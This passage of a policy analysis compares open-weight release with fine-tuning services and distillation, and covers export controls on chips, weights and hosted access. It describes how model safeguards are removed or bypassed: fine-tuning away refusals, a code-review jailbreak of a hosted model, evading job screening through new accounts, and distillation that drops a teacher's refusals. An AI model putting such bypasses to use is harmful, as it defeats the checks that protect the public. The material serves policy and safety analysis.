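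Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising approach, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, even after its refusals are removed. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite work from 2025, including a study by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. The O'Brien team's filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, but it also removed many harmless documents. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained on about twice as much biology-related text. The two models did about equally well on biology tests.

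Casper and colleagues suspect that the success of filtering training data depends on how much developers remove. The effect seems to last when developers filter out entire scientific fields, but not when they filter out narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues can't be sure, since developers often don't disclose how much they filtered. It's also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If filtering works for biology but not for hacking, a filtered open-weight model and an unfiltered hosted model that allows fine-tuning could be equivalent for a hacker, but the hosted model would be more dangerous in the hands of somebody trying to make a pathogen.

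### Detection, withdrawal and spread

A provider's control over fine-tuning jobs is more useful the more often its screening works, but there is little public evidence on how often that is. Casper and colleagues list monitoring of fine-tuning services as a useful safeguard but leave it out of their survey because it isn't specific to open weights. They also note that several of the model-tampering experiments they cite were run through such services, so providers have let harmful jobs through in the past.

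A simple calculation shows what screening would have to achieve. Let *q* be the chance that the provider catches a malicious job, and *n* the number of times the same person can try under a new account. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − *q*ⁿ

If *q* is 0.9, a person has a 10% chance of success with one try and about a 65% chance with ten. Good screening therefore achieves little unless the provider also keeps *n* small by checking who its customers are. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a provider may recognise a job it has refused before, and a customer may learn from each refusal.

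Open weights remove the provider's scrutiny, but the attacker's target may still notice the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of their professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker could afford that many tries when searching published code for flaws on a private machine, but someone attacking a live system would probably be detected long before making that many.

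A provider can delete a customised model after someone has misused it. This helps a lot against a long fraud campaign, but it does nothing to stop someone who needed only one answer and already has it.

Delaying open release also has some value. When Anthropic announced the hosted model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similar models. UK AISI likewise treats the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

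The two routes differ most in how far one person's work can spread. Suppose 1,000 people want a model without safeguards. If each submits one job to a fine-tuning service and the provider catches 90% of the jobs, about 100 people get the model, and all 1,000 risk being caught. With open weights, one person can modify the model and post it for the other 999. Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which modified open-weight image generators spread to become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

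The person who retrains the model need not mean any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI's study did not cover that possibility, so its worst-case estimate includes only what one attacker could do with gpt-oss. Other people's improvements could take the model further.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

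The equivalence argument is in effect a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available by other means. If attackers can get a capability through fine-tuning services, publishing weights with the same capability seems to add little. OpenAI applied a similar test in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It asked whether attackers could raise gpt-oss to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

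Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, and Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on one. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open-weight models, which probably made those models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. That error would overstate the risk gpt-oss added, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release the model. A developer that wanted a favourable result could choose a more generous baseline, for example by treating every hosted model as if it had no safeguards.

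A bigger problem arises when a regulator judges each release against the one before, because small increases in risk can add up. If the regulator approves any release that adds no more than *m* to the risk, then *n* releases can add as much as *n* × *m*. With a limit of 2 units, twelve releases could add 24, even though the regulator would have refused a single release that added 3.

General capability has already risen in this way. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, followed by Qwen3 at 145.8 in July, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in April. None of these open-weight models beat the one before it by more than 3.7 points, but the total gain over eleven months was 9.4 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each step was also smaller than the uncertainty around the individual scores,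 so a regulator comparing each model with the last might reasonably have concluded every time that nothing had changed. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but small gains in a dangerous skill can add up in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open-weight models to high or critical levels without any obvious jump.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a regulator has power only over what a release adds. If attackers can already download a model good enough for their purposes, blocking an equally capable one won't prevent any attacks, and it will deprive researchers and businesses of something useful. Attributing all the harm people could do with the new model to its release would count harm that would have happened anyway.

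This reply is right about a single decision, but a regulator usually makes rules for many releases, so it can affect the baseline for later ones. It could compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date, or combine the marginal test with an absolute ceiling, as OpenAI's two questions did. The reply is stronger when the baseline rises for reasons the regulator can't control. An American law against publishing weights could have stopped American developers but not the Chinese companies that released the GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

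Marginal reasoning also goes wrong when each route serves as the other's baseline. Gomes doubts the value of restricting open weights partly because hosted models can be fine-tuned. Uren (2026) argued in a June cybersecurity newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. If attackers could cause 50 units of harm with either route alone, and no more with both, closing one route would prevent nothing, so neither restriction would look worthwhile by itself. Closing both would prevent all 50 units.

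Uren's argument was also premature. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time, only matched hosted models from before Mythos, so keeping Mythos away from attackers still delayed their access to comparable capabilities.

### Which malicious users could switch

Only some malicious users can switch easily between access routes, but the equivalence argument treats them all as one group. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

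Equivalence is most plausible for a skilled person who works alone, has no suitable hardware and needs help only briefly. This person can prepare a training job, can easily afford the fee, and may finish before the provider reacts. If a provider offers fine-tuning access to a sufficiently capable model and screens jobs badly, the two routes are close to equivalent for this attacker, and a rule that covers only open weights would miss them.

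Someone with few skills who switches from open weights to a fine-tuning service has to replace a ready-made download with a fine-tuning job they may not know how to set up, at a company that may know their name. A criminal group that wants to run attacks for months has the skill but would depend on a provider that could close its account at any moment. A fine-tuning service is no substitute for anyone who wants to supply modified models to others, because they never receive the weights.

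No experiment in these sources measures how many people in each group would switch. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 participants at different skill levels, half with AI tools and half without. A similar trial could test whether the two routes are equivalent by giving one group an open-weight model and another a fine-tuning service with its normal screening.

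The premise that both routes supply the capability is easier to assess. It holds for anything that downloadable models and fine-tunable hosted models can both do. By late 2026, that includes some serious hacking. The premise fails for capabilities that only the newest hosted models have, if their providers either withhold fine-tuning access or keep effective filters on the customised versions.

Whether the premises about the rule's aim and coverage hold depends on the particular law. The premise about its aim fails if lawmakers only want to prevent irreversible releases. Even a rule that omits fine-tuning services may be almost as effective if providers already screen their customers well for their own reasons.

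Fine-tuning access is therefore a partial gap in a rule on open weights. Models already available for download weaken the rule more, because most of the users it displaces could keep using GLM-5.3 or a modified copy and would have no reason to turn to a fine-tuning service. The rule can still stop stronger models from being released for download, at least those from developers within its reach.

The argument is much stronger against a rule that covers fine-tuning access but not open weights, because a user who downloads a modified model instead gives up only a few months of progress in capability.

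## Distillation and rented chips: how controls on one route are bypassed through another

A control on one access route can become ineffective even if no malicious user switches to another, because a single company can use the controlled route to build a new model and then publish the weights. In 2026, US officials accused Chinese developers of doing this by training their models on the outputs of American hosted models and, in at least one case, by using restricted American chips, some of them in Thailand.

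### How distillation carries a capability out of a hosted service

Distillation works much like fine-tuning, with the teacher model's answers to the developer's questions as the training examples. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning steps are more useful, because the student model can then learn the method as well as the result.

The student becomes better at the kinds of task the developer asked about, but it is unlikely to pick up abilities that the questions never drew out. It also has to be fairly capable to begin with, or it may copy the style of good answers without being able to work out new ones. Distillation therefore makes a strong model cheaper to develop, but the developer still needs a lot of chips. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned of the practice in an April 2026 memo. According to a summary by ASIS International,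 an association of security professionals, he thought copies could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equally good.

Most of the teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student. The provider's filters and monitors run on its own servers, and the student learns refusals from the teacher only if its developer keeps them in the training examples. Kratsios warned that foreign developers could remove protections deliberately. A careful provider will have refused the most dangerous questions, so the teacher's answers should contain few direct instructions for an attack. But a student that has learned to find mistakes in ordinary software can also look for them in a bank's software. Distillation probably transfers hacking skills more easily than knowledge of dangerous pathogens, because a provider can withhold that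 knowledge without making the teacher worse at programming.

Blocking most of the requests slows distillation down but may not stop it. Suppose a developer needs *N* answers and requests *r* a day, and the provider blocks a share *b* of the requests. Collecting the answers then takes

*N* / (*r*(1 − *b*)) days

Suppose a developer needs 3 million answers from a hosted model and sends 100,000 requests a day. Collecting them takes 30 days if the provider blocks nothing and 300 days if it blocks 90% of requests. The delay is useful because the provider will probably have a better model by then, so good screening should make open-weight models lag further behind hosted ones. But the developer can get back to 30 days by opening ten times as many accounts, and the provider can't take back the answers it has already given.

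### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts, and attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach, so a usage limit on each account would have helped little.

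The dispute became much more public in July. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. On 22 July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US restricts, and had used similar servers in Thailand (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had claimed that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*).

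In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot had begun by mid-2025, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also claimed that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

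Moonshot had not replied publicly by 23 July. China's government has rejected similar accusations, attributing the country's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, the trade publication SC Media reported.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs. But copies of Claude's answers are all over the internet, and the test can't show whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts or how much K3 gained. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation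 claims. Others doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together.

The September advisory doesn't settle the matter, since the agencies belong to the government that had already accused Moonshot. The tests by CAISI and UK AISI measured K3's capabilities but not where they came from. Anthropic and the agencies give compatible accounts, and Greenblatt's result fits them, so large-scale distillation of American models probably took place. How much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less certain.

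### The November 2026 congressional report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities taken from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

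According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, this American product may have gained some of its skill from an American hosted model by way of a downloadable Chinese one. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

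The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak describes. They wanted to ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. They proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers could tell which models they were running. They also asked for tougher action against unauthorised distillation and closer scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers. Congress had enacted none of these recommendations when the report came out.

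The chairmen's plan for an American alternative included "lawful access" to leading American models for training. This would presumably mean distillation with permission, so their objection is to who distills American models and on what terms. Distillation would help American developers publish cheaper open-weight models, and anyone could download those too.

Most of the recommended restrictions would do little to keep a dangerous capability from an attacker. A ban on federal use protects the government from hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, but a criminal can still download the model. The risk to ordinary users is also uncertain, since the chairmen did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because of Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the chairmen "a bit handwavy"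 about specific dangers. He was more worried that American developers can't compete on price, since an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

### Buying a chip and renting one

Distillation provides training examples, but a developer still needs chips to train a model on those examples. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. But for years, such a company could apparently rent the same chips in another country. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys the chips and a company in Shenzhen pays to use them over the internet. The company can train a model and download the weights, even though the chips never enter China.

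Export law developed around things that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. Cloud companies had relied on this advice for nearly twenty years, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Treating rented computing power differently from exported hardware made sense when officials worried mainly that someone would take a machine apart or put it in a weapon. It makes much less sense when the purpose is to limit what people can compute, since they can do much the same computing on rented chips as on chips they own.

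In October 2023, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries without a licence if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS didn't expressly say whether this covered chips for a data centre that would rent them to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, so how much of the growth came from renting can't be determined from import figures alone.

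The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS apply export controls to remote use as well, but it would not itself ban any particular rental. Under the House version, before controlling a remote use, officials would have to determine that it could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy (the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's Senate sponsors argued that BIS had no authority under existing law to require a licence for remote use (statement from Senator McCormick's office, 2025). The research group IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate text's definition of cloud services too narrow (*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*).

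The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the banking committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law as of 18 November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some lawmakers also want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, possibly including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them.

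On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, BIS released an interim rule, due to take effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give companies from China, Russia or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

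This closes much of the gap for anyone training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips or more. But a customer can still rent enough chips to run or fine-tune a model, which can take far fewer than 750. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing Chinese developers than to keeping AI away from individual attackers, most of whom could also rent chips through a company from a country the rule doesn't cover.

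BIS may not have the authority for all of it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS also maintains that a licence was already required where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a court disagreed with BIS about its powers, the gap could reopen until Congress acted.

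### The "wrong target" criticism

The day after Kratsios's accusation, Kristian Stout (2026) of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation, argued in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Washington was aiming at the wrong thing. Bessent had threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign companies that American firms often need a licence to supply. But Stout pointed out that the alleged wrongdoing was chip smuggling and fraudulent access to an American company's API. Moonshot could have done both while keeping K3 entirely on its own servers.

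Stout thinks the company that runs the API should be the first line of defence, because it sees new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator does. Restricting open-weight models instead would protect American developers from the consequences of their poor security and give them less reason to improve it. It might also fail, because putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans could supply to the company but would not stop them from downloading a model it had already published.

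He is right that the law already covered much of the alleged conduct. Opening fraudulent accounts broke the providers' terms of use, and smuggling restricted servers into China was illegal. A new rule on open weights would not correct these enforcement failures. But if Moonshot only rented time on the servers in Thailand, it may have used a gap in the export rules, depending on how much of the data centre it used and whether BIS is right about the older rule.

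But Stout may expect too much of the providers. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and overseas intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. Providers have a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models, so the continued access suggests that blocking it is hard, not merely that they have neglected to do so.

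Points in the chairmen's foreword could be used to reply to Stout. Someone who downloads a model once can rename it, build it into other products, and strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Providers can close fraudulent accounts they discover, and officials can sometimes seize smuggled servers they find. If the resulting model is available only as a hosted service, governments can still pressure the company that runs it. Once the company publishes the weights, none of these remedies affects existing copies, so the loss of control is permanent even if the security failure was temporary.

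This is a good reason to worry more about distillation when the student's weights will be public, but restricting open-weight models wouldn't necessarily help. Washington can't forbid a company in Beijing to publish its weights, and a ban on American use would leave foreign attackers with the model. The permanence of a release supports Stout's remedy of tighter API security, since the last chance to prevent the loss comes before the student exists. It also supports chip controls, which he dismisses as expensive speed bumps, because delaying a step is more valuable when it can't be undone.

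Sanctions could still deter a developer from distilling American models, or persuade it to keep the weights private. Bessent aimed his threat at companies that steal, and said in the same statement that he supported open-source AI. Stout's criticism is therefore more persuasive against a ban on models than against the sanctions Bessent threatened. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the government added companies much closer to the target Stout had in mind: Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian companies.

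### Routes that are harmless in themselves

Distillation and rented chips can together produce a downloadable model that bypasses the provider's controls on its hosted one. A regulator who examined each route only for the harm people do directly through it would have little reason to control either. Rented chips give nobody a dangerous capability without a model to run or train on them, and most of the answers collected for distillation, such as help with a programming exercise, are harmless.

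In the earlier formula for the net reduction in harm, this raises *d* and *s*. The rule in the first invented example stopped 72 units of harm, but displacement cut the net reduction to 50.4. Suppose that rule covers hosted models, and a developer distills a leading one and publishes the student. Because the new download is better, 80% of the stopped users switch, up from half, and they are 90% as successful as before, up from 60%. The net reduction falls to 72 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 20 units, although the rule hasn't changed and everyone it applies to may still be obeying it.

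Lawmakers could take this reasoning too far. Textbooks and electricity also contribute to dangerous models, and a rule covering everything a developer uses would be overinclusive. A contributing route is worth controlling if developers depend on it heavily and have no good substitute. Advanced chips come fairly close to meeting that test, although China is developing its own. The case for controlling distillation is harder to judge, because the public evidence doesn't show how much weaker Kimi K3 would have been without Claude's answers.

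## US federal rules that cover hosted models and leave open weights out

Since January 2025, the US government has introduced three measures covering the most capable AI models that leave out open weights. The AI diffusion rule controlled the transfer of unpublished weights to other countries, a Commerce Department directive barred foreigners from two hosted models, and a review programme lets developers show certain models to the government before release. Each had a different purpose, so the omission is a more serious fault in some than in others.

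### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the diffusion rule, a week before leaving office. The rule aimed to keep the most advanced models away from China and other "countries of concern" while letting trusted companies elsewhere benefit from them. It extended the existing export controls on AI chips and added a control on model weights, listed as ECCN 4E091 on the government's list of controlled items.

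The new control applied to the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a figure BIS used as a rough measure of capability. Anyone sending such weights to another country would need a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 allies, such as Germany and Japan, and refuse the rest. Companies based in those 18 countries would not need a licence if they protected the weights well enough. The control also covered models that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology.

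BIS was this strict because weights are easy to copy. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained them once could have permanent access to everything the model can do. Hosted use doesn't carry that risk, and BIS placed no new restrictions on foreigners who reach American models through an app or an API. Fine-tuning services would presumably have stayed open too, since their customers never receive the weights. BIS also warned cloud companies that training a controlled model on rented chips for a foreign-owned customer could lead to an illegal export.

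The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the fear of copying, because publishing weights gives everyone a copy. BIS said it knew of no open-weight model trained on that many calculations, and that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. It said independent researchers could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments could examine the models, and small companies could build products that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make. It gave the example of translation, where small companies had built many of the best apps on open-weight models.

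According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS didn't think any existing model met the terms of the new control, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Leaving out open weights therefore did no harm when BIS wrote the rule, but it would have created a partial gap once somebody published a model above the threshold. A developer would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused, to send such weights to one company in Brazil, but could have posted them online for everybody without one.

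New open-weight releases would also have weakened the control on closed models. BIS exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, on the reasonable ground that nobody would bother to steal the weaker model. In effect, the threshold was

the larger of 10²⁶ and *C*

where *C* is the number of calculations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. Suppose a developer published a model so good that matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Every closed model trained on fewer calculations than that would have dropped out of the control, including one trained on 2 × 10²⁶ that had needed a licence the day before. One developer's decision to publish would thus have changed the law for all its competitors.

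None of this happened, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, a complaint about the rule's burden that had little to do with its gaps.

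### Why export rules leave published information alone

BIS described its treatment of open weights as its "general practice". American export regulations generally don't apply to published technology or software, which roughly means anything made available to the public with no limits on passing it on. Publication can take place in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. A Chinese engineer can therefore read an American journal article on chip design without anyone applying for a licence.

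This exclusion is practical because a licence can't keep foreigners from getting information that is already public. It also lets scientists discuss their work without asking permission and avoids a constitutional dispute over whether published weights are protected speech.

The practical reason for exempting open weights applies fully to weights that are already public. It doesn't apply to weights that only their developer holds, because publication itself would give foreigners the capability. Publishing a model both removes it from export control and makes control most difficult.

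The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have treated weights differently, since the exclusion for published material has exceptions. A note that BIS reprinted in the diffusion rule says the government controls encryption software for what it does, not for any information it contains, so BIS doesn't treat it like other software. Weights are similar, because people download them to run them and hardly anybody could learn much by reading the numbers. BIS nevertheless exempted published weights after comparing their benefits and risks, and said the government would keep watching for risks that might require action. Defenders of the exemption therefore can't just cite the general practice of excluding published material, but also have to show that the comparison still favours openness now that open-weight models are much more capable.

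### The directive on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted hosted access to two Anthropic models, a route the diffusion rule had left open. It told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable had hundreds of millions of users, while Mythos was open to a smaller group that included companies running critical infrastructure.

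Commerce cited national security in its letter but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it thought officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

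Anthropic had never claimed that Fable's safeguards were perfect. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a few tasks, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but the company expected that somebody eventually would. It therefore also monitored use of the model and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attacks. If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is right, the government shut down a model over a capability that was already widely available, though the company had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial.

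Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, whereas the diffusion rule had let American companies' foreign staff work with controlled weights without a licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who criticise the directive, note that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. The order would have shut out a smaller share, because many foreign-born employees are American citizens. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

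The government lifted the control on Mythos on 26 June and the one on Fable on 30 June (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). Kahn thought the US was in effect licensing leading models while denying it, and that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along.

For those two or three weeks, the control was overinclusive because it cut off Americans whom the directive didn't name and foreigners who only wanted help with ordinary work. But foreigners could still use other companies' hosted models or download open weights. On 13 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could run without worrying about borders.

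This gap was almost complete if officials wanted to stop people from finding the simple flaws in the demonstration, since many models could find them, but much smaller if they feared Mythos's more advanced abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a cybersecurity firm's claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos, but Kahn was sceptical. The firm's evidence suggested that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws, but didn't show that it could combine several into a working attack without human help, which was what made Mythos unusual.

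Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such controls are self-defeating. In their view, when the US government shows that it can cut off access to an American model overnight, foreign governments and businesses will turn to open weights, mostly Chinese ones. They cite three models as evidence: GLM-5.2, one that the city of Rio de Janeiro published a day later, and a Japanese one whose developer advertised it as free of export-control risk. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

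This evidence is weaker than they suggest. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so at most the directive influenced its timing and advertising. Much of the growth on OpenRouter came before the directive, and low prices could explain much of it. The businesses that switched were also mostly harmless, so we can learn little about attackers from their departure. Their departure still weakens security, because if many businesses learn to run open-weight models, those models will become easier for everyone to use, including people whom a hosted provider would have caught.

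### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's legal theory was that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. Under the export regulations, exporting ordinarily means sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The obvious objection is that someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

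BIS's past positions support this objection. The diffusion rule controlled transfers of weights but not access through an API. The bureau's old advice was that renting out computing power is not an export, even though somebody who rents a machine has more control over it than somebody who uses a hosted model.

A defender of the directive could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explains to a foreigner how to make a restricted weapon component, the explanation may be an export, just as it may be if an engineer wrote it. But this argument doesn't cover most of what people ask chatbots for. A broader argument could be that foreigners can use a capability through a hosted model much as they could if they held the weights. This fits the purpose of export control better than its wording, and it would be difficult to limit to AI, since people abroad also get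 useful capabilities from American search engines and design software.

Lifting the directive removed the immediate reason to settle whether hosted use is an export, but the answer still affects what BIS can control. If hosted use is an export, BIS can shut down a hosted model with a letter, while published weights remain outside its regulations. The government would then have more power over hosted models, whose providers can already monitor and cut off users, than over published weights, whose users nobody can monitor or cut off. If hosted use isn't an export, BIS would need a new law to control either hosted models or published weights.

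### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary way for developers to submit models for review. The government would see a model up to 30 days before its developer released it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The purpose was to strengthen American computer systems without holding back American AI.

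The order followed a dispute inside the administration. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that in May Trump rejected a draft that included a 90-day review, which the article describes as mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* says that the draft, like the final order, ruled out mandatory licensing, so the change may have been smaller than it looked.

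Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. The best account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on people briefed on the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives a similar description. The table compares these accounts with the order.

| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
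|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a set level of hacking ability | Closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks |
| Open weights | No distinction between open and closed models | Excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
| Who is in charge | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration share the review |
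| Conditions during review | Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on use by the developer's own staff |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The order does not require excluding open-weight models. It defines a "covered frontier model" by what the model can do, and a developer of open weights could take part as easily as any other developer, since it also holds the weights privately until release. The order forbids officials to use it as a basis for mandatory approval of the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, but that protects every developer equally. The framework reportedly made the order's capability test, which had applied to any access route, depend on how the developer plans to release the model.

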